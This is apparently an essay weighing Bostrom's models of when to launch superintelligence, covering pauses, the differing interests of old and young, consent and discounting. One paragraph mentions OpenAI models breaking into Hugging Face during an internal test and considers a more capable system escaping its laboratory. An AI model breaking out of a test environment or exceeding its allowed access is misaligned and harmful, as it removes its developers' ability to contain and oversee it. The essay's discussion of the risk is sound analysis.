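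If developers can also speed up Phase 1, it is often best to do so. Suppose AGI is five years away and a launch today would carry a 20% risk. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and so launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. With a starting risk of 80%, there is no reason to hurry, and the best launch date is 2.2 years after AGI arrives on its normal schedule. Bostrom's general advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before launching it.

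A pause is much more valuable at the start of Phase 2 than before AGI exists. At a rate of 10% a year, six weeks of safety work before AGI would remove about 1% of the risk, compared with about 13% for six weeks at the start of Phase 2. If Bostrom's rates are roughly right, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would have done more good later, unless current models are already close enough to AGI for researchers to learn from them at the faster rate.

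The idea that researchers learn more from more capable systems has some support. Amodei gave a similar reason for thinking a slowdown made little sense in 2023. But in Bostrom's model a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so keeping a powerful system in the laboratory is completely safe. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test. If a more capable system could escape in the same way, rushing to build it would make the danger arrive sooner, and the pause would begin too late to prevent it.

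The model also assumes that developers can shorten Phase 1 without making the system more dangerous. A company that hurried might build a system that is harder to understand, or skip the preparations that make the early months of Phase 2 so productive.

In another version, developers do not know how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its current risk, so one with a 20% chance of causing extinction has an 80% chance of passing. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but are little help in distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

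Even these weak tests help, because developers can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom concludes that a government should choose a rule for responding to evidence rather than fix a launch date. The rule is useful only if the people in charge will hold a system back when it fails a test.

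### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. In the models, a single decision-maker can set the launch date, while real pauses depend on companies and governments with different aims.

A pause could come so early that people see no benefit and refuse another when it would help more. It could push development into secret projects or towards less careful countries. If it exempted national security, more of the work would move to the military, with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving while large projects were on hold, making progress dangerously fast when the pause ended.

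A pause might also last too long, because on each proposed launch date people might prefer to wait a little longer. Competition would usually prevent this, but a single world authority could keep postponing the launch indefinitely. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require enough surveillance and control to increase the risk of a global dictatorship.

These dangers differ with the kind of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses in his tables. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of bad rules or a permanent ban. An international agreement can stop a race between countries, but members may cheat, and strict enforcement leaves nowhere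 for development to continue if the ban turns out to be a mistake. He suggests that the United States and China might instead agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

Not pausing is also risky, and Bostrom's list of the dangers of pausing contains no probabilities. A pause with a one in ten chance of failing might still be worth trying if success would remove a large part of the risk. The list is therefore most useful for choosing between kinds of pause.

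### Whether people could live longer without superintelligence

All of these results assume that superintelligence is the main hope of escaping old age. One reader objected that Bostrom never estimates the chance that biotechnology will greatly extend life without superintelligence. If it does, launching early risks centuries of life that people might have had anyway.

In the launch-or-never calculation, if people alive now have a 20% chance of living another 1,400 years through ordinary medicine, and otherwise live another 40, their expected remaining life without a launch is 312 years. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 78%. If the chance is 50%, the highest acceptable risk is 49%.

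Smaller medical advances would also change the best date. If new treatments halved the death rate in Bostrom's formula, the best delay in the example with a 20% risk would rise from 8 months to more than six years. An advance could change the best date even before it arrived, if people could see it coming. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as would die in less than ten years at today's death rates.

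He also runs the two-phase model with the death rate falling to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. If AGI is available now and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a starting risk of 80%, it rises from 6.3 years to 18. With a starting risk of 20%, it stays at 1.3 years, partly because the model discounts later years and assumes that safety work soon slows down. If ageing were already cured, people might still eventually want a superintelligence because it could improve their lives, but they would have far less reason to hurry.

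Bostrom doubts that this will happen soon. New treatments need long trials and then years to reach most of the world. He thinks systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise death rates at first, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by provoking a war. If death rates doubled, the 6.3-year pause would shrink to 2.6 years.

Barnett is also sceptical that specialised medical AI would be enough. He argues that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects a cure for ageing to need the same kind of broad economic progress, which general-purpose AI could speed up. This is a good reason to doubt that a medical program alone could cure ageing. But it also applies to superintelligence, since new factories and clinical trials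 would still take time after a launch.

The objection therefore weakens Bostrom's case for speed but doesn't refute it. How much it weakens the case depends on how likely a breakthrough is within each living person's lifetime. A treatment that arrives in 30 years would be in time for most of today's children, but too late for nearly everyone who is now 85.

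## Old and young, rich and poor, and the question of consent

The launch dates in Bostrom's main results suit an average person with 40 years left. Many people have far more or far less time than that, and those who expect to die soon lose the most by waiting.

### Ten years left or sixty

Doris is 79 and has about 10 years left, while Leo is 20 and has about 60. Bostrom's timing formula treats these lifespans as yearly death rates of 10% and 1.7%. The table shows the best launch delay for each of them if safety work lowers the launch risk by 10% a year and a successful launch would give either of them another 1,400 years.

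| Risk of a launch today | Doris (10 years left) | Average person (40 years left) | Leo (60 years left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 4 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 9.4 years | 12.7 years |
| 80% | 4.8 years | 13.8 years | 17.2 years |

If the risk today is 50%, Doris and Leo would each lose a lot from a launch on the other's preferred date. Waiting 12.7 years, as Leo would prefer, would cut Doris's expected remaining life from about 700 years to 350, because she has only a 28% chance of surviving that long. Launching after 4 months, as Doris would prefer, would cut Leo's from about 1,000 years to 720.

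The real gap is wider, because death rates rise with age. Leo already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects everyone to have after a successful launch, so he has no reason to hurry until he begins to age. If death rates stay at that level until 30 and then double every eight years, roughly as they do in rich countries, a starting risk of 50% would lead Leo to wait about 28 years and Doris about 3.

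People who are poor or miserable also have more reason to want an early launch, because they give up less if it fails. This matters less the more years a successful launch would add. If it would give someone 60 more years instead of 40, the highest risk she should accept rather than never launching is 33% if her present life is as good as life after the launch, and 83% if it is only a quarter as good. If it would give her 1,400 years, those figures are 97% and 99%.

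One of Bostrom's readers doubted that everyone would get the longer life. Suppose a farm worker with 40 years left has only a 1% chance of receiving the new treatments, and would otherwise live out those years. The highest risk she should accept is then 25%, down from 97% if she were certain to receive them. The poor have the most to gain from a launch only if its benefits reach them.

### Priority for the worse off

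Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the old, the sick and the poor shortens the best delay, because they tend to do better with an early launch. Suppose a hypothetical village has equal numbers of people like Doris and people like Leo. With a starting risk of 50% and the formula's constant death rates, adding up everyone's expected years gives a best delay of 4.2 years. Counting each year twice for people like Doris shortens it to 2.4 years.

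This extra weight is separate from the idea that an extra year does more good in a short life than in a long one. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a gift of a hundred dollars. The money usually helps a poor person more, but a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi might benefit just as much. Even then, a prioritarian would rather give it to the poor person.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger, so their youth doesn't mean they can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, and the difference in age offsets only part of that gap.

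Whether Doris counts as worse off than Leo depends on how length of life affects how well off someone is. Bostrom considers four possibilities.

| What makes someone better off | Who is worse off | Effect on the best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Having more years left | The old | Shorter |
| Having already lived more years | The young | Longer |
| Having a longer life in total | In rich countries, people of about 80 | Shorter |
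| Reaching about 70 | Those who may die before then, mostly the young | Longer |

Today's children can expect decades of medical progress, which helps explain the third row even though an 80-year-old has already lived a long time. A centenarian has already lived longer than most newborns will. In poor countries the pattern is less clear because more infants die.

Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived are what matters. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a medicine that would let either of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because she has lived less. The example is persuasive, but many people who favour the young care about total lifespan, and either patient would have the same total with the medicine.

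Bostrom assigns these weights by how people would fare without AI. A prioritarian could instead assign them by how people's lives turn out, in which case few would be worse off than a child killed by a failed launch. Suppose the value of a life rises with the logarithm of its length, so doubling the length of any life counts as the same improvement. For a five-year-old who would otherwise live to 80, the highest acceptable risk of launching now rather than never falls from 95% to 51%. For Doris, it falls only from 99% to 96%. Concern for the worse off can therefore be a reason for caution as well as for speed.

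### Whether seventy years is enough

Bostrom calls the fourth possibility the "full cup" view. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer adds little, just as a full cup can hold no more. The view resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, according to which people who die young miss out on a share of life that others get. But if people normally lived to 500, the fair share would grow, while a full cup would still be about 70 years.

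The full-cup view lengthens the best delay because it removes most of the value of living for 1,400 years. It also means the young have much more to lose than the old, since a failed launch could deprive Leo of most of his 70 years, while Doris has already had hers.

In the strictest version, years after 70 are worth nothing. Without AI, Leo can expect to live about 47 of the 50 years before he turns 70, using the rich-country death rates above. After a successful launch, he can expect to live about 49 of them. The highest risk he should accept is about 4%, compared with 96% if all years count. If life after the launch were twice as good, he should accept a risk of up to about 52%, so even someone with this view might take a large risk for a better life.

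Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. If a superintelligence restored people's health and their friends lived on too, he sees no reason why life should lose its value at 70. He cites Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. A year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less.

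This is good evidence against the strictest version, since these patients valued their time highly even in poor health. It is weaker evidence about very long lives, because someone can want another year at 80 without thinking her 900th year would be worth as much as her 30th. It also doesn't refute the fair innings argument. Doris may want ten more years as much as Leo does, but Leo may have a stronger claim to them because he has had 20 years and she has had 79. Someone who accepts that argument has a reason to protect the young from an early gamble.

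### What people want besides a longer life

Jan Kulveit, replying to Bostrom online, objected that sums of healthy years leave out much of what people care about, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand. Another reader pointed out that many people find the pursuit of immortality repellent. The result Bostrom counts as a success might be a loss for them.

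Bostrom replies that concern for family may lead Doris to want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but may also lead Leo to want an earlier one for the sake of his grandparents. Bostrom thinks these two effects roughly cancel out.

The village example supports him. Suppose Doris and Leo each care half as much about the other's expected years as about their own. With a starting risk of 50%, Doris's preferred delay rises from 4 months to 2.4 years, and Leo's falls from 12.7 years to 6.8. They disagree less, but the best delay for the two of them together is still 4.2 years. It would be longer if grandparents cared more about their grandchildren than their grandchildren cared about them.

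Concern for the unborn doesn't cancel in this way. People who have not been born can't die during the wait, so caring about them is mostly a reason to make the launch safer. In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis leaves this concern out. Bostrom accepts that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he has not done.

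Readers disagreed about how strong this wish is. One argued that people reveal their priorities by having fewer children and voting on issues that affect the living. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. The falling birth rate is weak evidence, because a couple who want only one child may still care deeply whether humanity survives. The wish also need not be very strong to matter. If people are willing to give up even a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, the best delay can be about a decade longer.

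### Killing most people so that a few live longer

Bostrom's launch-or-never comparison has a threshold of about 97% for the risk of extinction. In footnote 21, he adds that this risk can also be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader based an objection on this footnote. Suppose a government could kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and so let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years of life per person, slightly more than the 40 they have now. A 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years gives the same average.

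Almost everyone would find the killing monstrous. The reader argues that anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should find the gamble even worse, because 240 million survivors could rebuild after the killing, while the gamble would probably leave no survivors. So someone who rejects the killing should also reject the gamble.

Bostrom answered that the comparison measures life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology advance. Some people also object to very unequal outcomes, even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. The killing would leave a few winners and a vast number of losers, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate.

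These differences are real, but the sum leaves them out and gives both plans the same score. The objection also doesn't depend on the extreme figure. A 5% risk of extinction scores the same as killing 400 million people for certain, and most people would refuse to kill that many even to give everyone else a very long life. Governments do accept some deaths in return for wider benefits, for instance when they approve a vaccine that can kill, but those risks are tiny and people can usually refuse the vaccine.

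### Häggström's demand for consent

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but at least he asks them. Häggström objects that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives his company may be risking.

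A doctor needs each patient's informed consent. Häggström concedes that this rule doesn't transfer easily to large projects, because no project affecting many people could go ahead if everyone on Earth had a veto. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less shouldn't be called "informed consent", because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it well.

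In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström thinks it reasonable to require "consent from a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist. When a reader raised a similar complaint, Bostrom said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still study the trade-offs to inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, though it leaves open who should decide for humanity.

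Supporters of an early launch can reply that delay also leads to deaths without consent. Nobody would ask the people who died waiting whether they agreed to wait, and many of them might gladly have taken a large risk for a cure. The usual answer is that a launch would expose people to a new danger, while waiting leaves them with dangers they already face. That answer is more convincing when a company decides to wait than when a government stops others from launching, because the government would be blocking help that someone was willing to give.

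A vote would also tend to favour the young. With rich-country death rates and a starting risk of 50%, a person of 31, close to the world's median age, would do best to wait about 23 years. Doris would almost certainly be dead by then. Bostrom warns that the delay might never end if the people with influence are never very old or very sick, because each new group could have its own reasons to wait.

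No voting rule can ensure that everyone consents. If 60% of people agreed to a launch, the other 3.2 billion would face the risk without having agreed to it. If 60% refused, some of the remaining 40% would die waiting. Häggström's rule matters mainly when there is no clear majority either way, and in that case nobody may launch. The best argument for this is that people who wait can change their minds later but nobody can undo an extinction, though Doris could reply that her own death would be irreversible too.

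### What the public says about the risk

Häggström guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't reveal his, but warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every model carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

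Polls have mostly asked simpler questions. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. About 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some of these voters may use "likely" loosely, and others may worry but see nothing they can do. Either way, AI was far from the central election issue that Häggström thinks consent requires.

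The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asks people to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts them as aware of the danger from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers without prompting. Awareness matters for informed consent because people can hardly agree to a danger they have never thought about. But people can name AI without understanding the risk, or leave it out because they think three other dangers are greater.

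A comment on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes a poll by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Only 5% of respondents supported fast, unregulated development of advanced AI, and 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI without proof that it was safe. Few people would say they favour anything described as "unregulated", so the 5% probably understates support for moving quickly. The answers also don't show how much risk people would accept, because "safe" could mean a one in a million chance of disaster or a one in a hundred chance. To measure that, a survey would have to state both the danger and the possible benefit, such as a cure for ageing.

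The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

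People chose to sign, so the number of signatories doesn't show what share of the public agrees. The statement also doesn't define "strong public buy-in" or specify which public has to give it. Strong support in the United States alone might satisfy some signatories, but Americans are about 4% of the world's population, far short of the majority Häggström wants.

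## Discounting: reasons for giving later welfare less weight

Even a vote of everyone alive would leave out people not yet born. An adviser could accept that these people have claims and still give their welfare less weight because it comes later. Economists routinely discount later benefits in this way when they assess a dam or a climate policy. Whether that is fair depends on the reason for it.

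### The Ramsey rule

The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government values future consumption less than present consumption. Consumption here includes leisure and clean air as well as things people buy. At a rate of 3%, a government would give up at most about £97 of consumption this year to gain £100 next year.

Economists usually work out the rate from a formula that the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey developed in 1928:

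social discount rate = ρ + *ηg*

- ρ is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later.
- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- *η* measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. If *η* is 2, it does a quarter as much.

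Suppose *ρ* is zero and consumption grows by 2% a year, doubling in about 35 years. The social discount rate is then 2% if *η* is 1 and 4% if *η* is 2. If a disaster made later generations poorer, *g* would be negative and their goods could count for more than ours.

Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* describes a thought experiment by the economist Anthony Atkinson that helps in choosing a value for *η*. An official takes money from someone who has £50,000 and gives it to someone who has £20,000, but some of it leaks on the way. A person who would accept a leak of up to 60% has an *η* of 1, and one who would accept up to 80% has an *η* of about 1.75. Greaves adds that *η* also has to represent how much people dislike risk and how much they mind inequality between generations. Someone could reasonably feel differently about each of these.

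The *ηg* part of the formula is a reason to discount goods, because a pound adds less to a rich person's welfare than to a poor person's. It is not a reason to discount welfare itself. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* mentions accidental deaths from escaped radiation as a harm we might impose on future people. If the victims were ten times as rich as us, losing £100 would hurt them less, but they would lose just as many years by dying at 30. A government that applied a 4% annual rate to lives would treat 50 deaths a century from now as less bad than one death today.

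The difference between discounting money and discounting welfare matters more if AI speeds up growth. With growth of 10% a year and an *η* of 1, a pound in thirty years would be worth about 5p today, but this would give no reason to care less about a death then.

### Three reasons that are easy to mistake for pure time preference

Parfit (1981), in *An attack on the social discount rate*, argues that the usual justifications for discounting fail. These include probability, opportunity cost, future wealth and special relationships. Each can be a good reason to give some later effects less importance, but none shows that later welfare matters less.

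One such reason is that there may be nobody left to benefit. The economist Nicholas Stern, in his 2007 review of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance each year that something other than climate change would wipe out humanity. A benefit due in a century then has about a 90% chance of reaching anyone. Stern used this 0.1% as the value of ρ, though he rejected pure time preference. This shortcut works only if a policy leaves the risk of extinction unchanged. Launching a superintelligence could change that risk, so the calculation has to include it explicitly.

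People are also unsure what their actions will do, but their confidence doesn't fall by a fixed percentage each year. An engineer may be surer that a waste container will leak within 300 years than an economist is about next year's share prices. Someone who doubts a forecast should lower the probability of that effect, however near or distant it is.

Opportunity cost is what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. If £1 million earns 3% a year after inflation, it grows to about £19 million in a century. Spending it now to prevent £10 million of damage in 100 years looks wasteful, because a fund could compensate the victims and have money left over. This assumes that somebody will keep the money invested and pay the victims, and that money can make up for what they lost, which it cannot do in the case of extinction.

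Greaves points out that opportunity cost and Ramsey's formula are relevant to different questions. If the social discount rate is 2%, a project that returns 3% is better than consuming the money now, but one that returns 5% is better still. A high market return is therefore a reason to choose the 5% project over the 3% one, not a reason to consume the money now.

### What a small rate does over centuries

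At a constant discount rate ρ, welfare *t* years from now has a weight of e^(−ρ*t*). An endless future with the same welfare every year is then worth 1/ρ years of present welfare.

| Yearly rate ρ | Weight of a life 100 years away | Weight of a life 500 years away | Value of an endless, steady future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 1,000 years |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 200 years |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 100 years |
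| 3% | 5% | 0.00003% | 33 years |

Imran's advice depends on which of these rates he uses. If 130 million people were born every year without end, they would together count for as much as 130 billion present people at a rate of 0.1%, 26 billion at 0.5% and 13 billion at 1%. His advice to wait ten years requires a future population of more than about 21 billion, so he would recommend waiting at the two lower rates and launching at 1%.

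Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. If domain experts are right about the danger, then in one version of his model faster science does more harm than good when the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. At a ρ of 1%, a steady, endless future is worth exactly 100 years. But superforecasters, people with a good record of short-term predictions, put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times lower than the experts did. If they are right, the future would have to be worth vastly more before slowing science made sense, so a low discount rate alone does not settle whether to slow it.

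### The case for counting every year equally

Ramsey rejected pure time preference, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had before him. The basic argument appeals to impartiality. Curing a headache does the same amount of good in any year if the sufferer and her circumstances are the same. Some critics of utilitarianism agree. Mogensen notes in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that John Rawls, a leading critic, also saw no grounds for pure time preference. Simon Caney argues that living later does not make a person less deserving or her needs less pressing.

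The economist Tyler Cowen makes a further argument. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly happier in the next, and nobody else would be affected. It seems obviously better for her to live later. But if ρ is 1%, moving her life 100 years later cuts its weight to 37%, so the discounted total would rise only if the later life were at least 2.7 times as good.

Discounting also has odd results for the past. If the same 3% rate applied backwards, a death 100 years ago would be about 20 times as bad as one today. A government could discount only the future, but then its judgements would change as time passed. Greaves illustrates this with Ben, who enjoys every doughnut equally but values a pleasure 60% less for each day of delay. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he no longer discounts either day, so he regrets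 his choice, as he could have foreseen. Greaves considers this a milder fault than making a plan while knowing you will abandon it, because Ben has no chance to reverse his decision.

Pure time preference affects people alive now as well as the unborn. A pain this year counts the same for a 79-year-old as for a 20-year-old, but the 20-year-old's life as a whole counts for less because more of it lies in later years. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) calculates that at a rate of 3%, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Few supporters of discounting would defend ranking family members this way.

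Eden, in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, finds that a social discount rate below the market interest rate is right only if moving consumption from the old to the young is desirable. Anyone who wants the government to use such a rate should therefore support that transfer today.

### Extreme saving, endless futures and impatient voters

A common argument for pure time preference is that people today would otherwise have to sacrifice too much. Money invested for later generations can keep growing, so if their welfare counts fully, almost any sacrifice may seem worthwhile. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, giving later welfare equal weight would require people to save at least two-thirds of their income.

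A simple model shows where such figures come from. Suppose investment always returns *R* a year and people save a share *s* of their income, so that consumption grows at a rate of *sR*. Saving is at its best level when the return equals the social discount rate:

*R* = ρ + *ηsR*, which gives *s* = (*R* − ρ)/(*ηR*).

If ρ is zero, the best share is 1/*η*, or two-thirds when *η* is 1.5. With the same *η* and an *R* of 5%, raising ρ to 2% lowers the share to 40%.

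This is more troubling than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism asks the rich to give away most of their money because, as Greaves notes, the people who benefit from these savings would already be richer than those who make the sacrifice. But someone who thinks saving two-thirds is absurd could choose a higher *η* instead of a positive ρ, since an *η* of 3 lowers the share to one-third even if ρ is zero. Expecting more technical progress would also reduce the need to save.

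Cowen and Parfit reply that equal weight does not imply a duty to maximise total welfare, so no generation has to ruin itself for the next. Arrow himself ends up with a similar view, in which each generation recognises a duty to treat all generations equally but doesn't feel bound to sacrifice itself completely. Limiting sacrifice directly also seems more precise than applying a discount rate, which gives future deaths less weight even when preventing them would require almost no sacrifice.

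A more technical argument for discounting concerns futures that never end. If every generation's welfare is above some positive minimum, the total is infinite, so comparing totals cannot show which of two such futures is better. Suppose that in one future every second generation flourishes and the rest are miserable. In another, half of those miserable generations flourish too, which is better for some and worse for nobody. But both futures contain infinitely many flourishing and infinitely many miserable generations, so rearranging the first can produce the second. Someone who thinks the order of generations never matters must therefore call the two futures equally good. Tjalling Koopmans and later economists proved more general conflicts between impartiality and other plausible principles.

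Any positive ρ makes the totals finite, provided welfare in each period has an upper limit. But Partha Dasgupta replies that an arbitrarily small rate would be enough, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, which would have no noticeable effect for trillions of years. The argument therefore doesn't support the rates of 1% or more that matter for policy. Greaves thinks this is perhaps the most powerful practical reply.

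Other supporters of pure time preference appeal to democracy. Most people would rather have a pleasure sooner, and a government should perhaps respect what its citizens want. The economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its present members. Arthur Pigou, an earlier economist, thought a government should also act as a trustee for the unborn and protect them from our impatience.

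Even on Marglin's view, people's impatience about their own lives isn't enough to justify discounting the welfare of later generations. A woman can prefer one holiday this year to a slightly better one next year without thinking that her grandchildren's welfare matters less than her own. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) accepts that satisfying such preferences may justify discounting within a life, but says this reason doesn't apply when the costs and benefits fall on different people. If voters did think their grandchildren's welfare mattered less than their own, the argument from democracy would apply, but Pigou's question about the unborn would remain.

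### Whether closeness fades with the years

The remaining argument is that people are permitted to favour those close to them. A parent may favour her own child without denying that strangers have equal standing, and Mogensen extends this to later generations. The next generation will be our children, nephews and nieces, the one after our grandchildren and their cousins, and so on. If permissible partiality weakens as people become more distantly related, we may give each generation less weight than the one before.

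Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when someone inflicts a grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people think the driver of a runaway trolley may divert it so that it kills one person instead of five, but would judge differently if that one person were the driver's own child.

Parfit's other objection limits the argument much more. Partiality gives relatives extra weight on top of the concern owed to everyone. As that extra weight fades, a distant descendant should count no less than a living stranger. A constant discount rate eventually gives the descendant less weight than that. Mogensen calculates that at 1.5% a year, someone living 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 as much as someone alive today. To justify that, we would have to value a small benefit to one of us more than the same benefit to 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen calls this excessive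 clan loyalty and suggests the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

Closeness also falls in steps, from child to grandchild, rather than smoothly with the years, and people of the same generation may be born decades apart. If the extra weight halves with each generation of 25 years, the equivalent discount rate is about 2.8% a year at first, but it must then fall towards zero as the weight nears its minimum. A woman also has a reason to favour her granddaughter over a stranger born on the same day, but no reason to favour a stranger born in 2030 over one born in 2130.

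To justify a single rate for everyone, Mogensen considers what all living people together have reason to do. He imagines that Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning. The two mothers can save two of the three, but only if they act together. Neither has a special reason to save the other's child, yet together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, everyone alive today might together have a special reason to care about the next generation, since it will consist entirely of their children.

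This fits a global decision about climate or AI better than a national one, because many of the people one country's policy affects will be descendants of foreigners. It also leaves open what kind of group "everyone alive" is, since eight billion people, unlike the two mothers who can agree on a rescue, have no shared way of deciding.

Even if the argument succeeds, it limits sacrifice less than ordinary discounting. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come and each counts for 1/500, together they count as much as 200 billion present people, so Imran would still advise waiting. Mogensen accepts that, on this view, concern for a large enough future population could dominate decisions.

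### What experts recommend

The best-known dispute about discounting is between Stern and the American economist William Nordhaus. Stern used 0.1% for the chance of extinction, an *η* of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gave a social discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used a rate of about 4.5%. A benefit of £1 million in 100 years is worth about £247,000 today at Stern's rate but only £11,000 at Nordhaus's. This difference largely explains why Stern called for immediate, large cuts in emissions while Nordhaus preferred to start slowly.

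Nordhaus argued that market returns show the right discount rate, and accused Stern of imposing his own ethics on the world. Stern's defenders reply that investment returns do not show what people owe their descendants. Market returns also leave out harms to third parties, such as pollution, so they can overstate an investment's benefit to society.

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed a wider group for *Discounting disentangled* (2018). They contacted 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals and used 197 responses, 185 of which included numbers. The median recommended discount rate for effects more than a century away was 2%, and answers ranged from 0% to 10%. More than three-quarters found 2% acceptable.

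They agreed less about pure time preference. Zero was the most common answer, and 38% of those who answered chose a rate no higher than 0.1%. But the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and one person chose 8%. Most did not simply apply Ramsey's formula. When applied to each economist's own values for ρ, *η* and growth, the formula gave a median of 3%, one percentage point higher than the rate they recommended. Those who mentioned uncertainty or the growing scarcity of nature tended to recommend lower rates.

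In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to philosophers. They identified 46 with relevant publications, of whom 29 replied. Only 15 gave any numbers, partly because many disliked reducing the problem to a formula.

| | Economists (median) | Philosophers (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Social discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
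| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| *η* | 1 | 1.25 |

Nesje and colleagues put the two groups' median values for ρ and *η* into a climate model and got almost the same cost to society for a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020: $227 with the economists' values and $219 with the philosophers'. The philosophers' lower ρ gives the future more weight, but their higher *η* gives less weight to goods that richer people will consume.

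This agreement would not extend to extinction. ρ matters most when the loss is lives rather than goods. At the economists' median ρ, an endless, steady future is worth as much as 200 undiscounted years, compared with more than 1,300 at the philosophers' median. The second figure is very rough because it is based on so few philosophers. Both professions were divided, and one philosopher thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people who are nearer and dearer.

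### Why uncertainty makes the rate fall over time

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that when people don't know which discount rate is right, they should average the present values that the candidate rates produce, rather than the rates themselves. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, for example, they would calculate the present value at each rate and average the two results, instead of discounting at 3%.

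| When £100 arrives | Value today at 1% | Value today at 5% | Average | Single rate that gives this average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | £90 | £61 | £76 | 2.8% |
| In 100 years | £37 | 67p | £19 | 1.7% |
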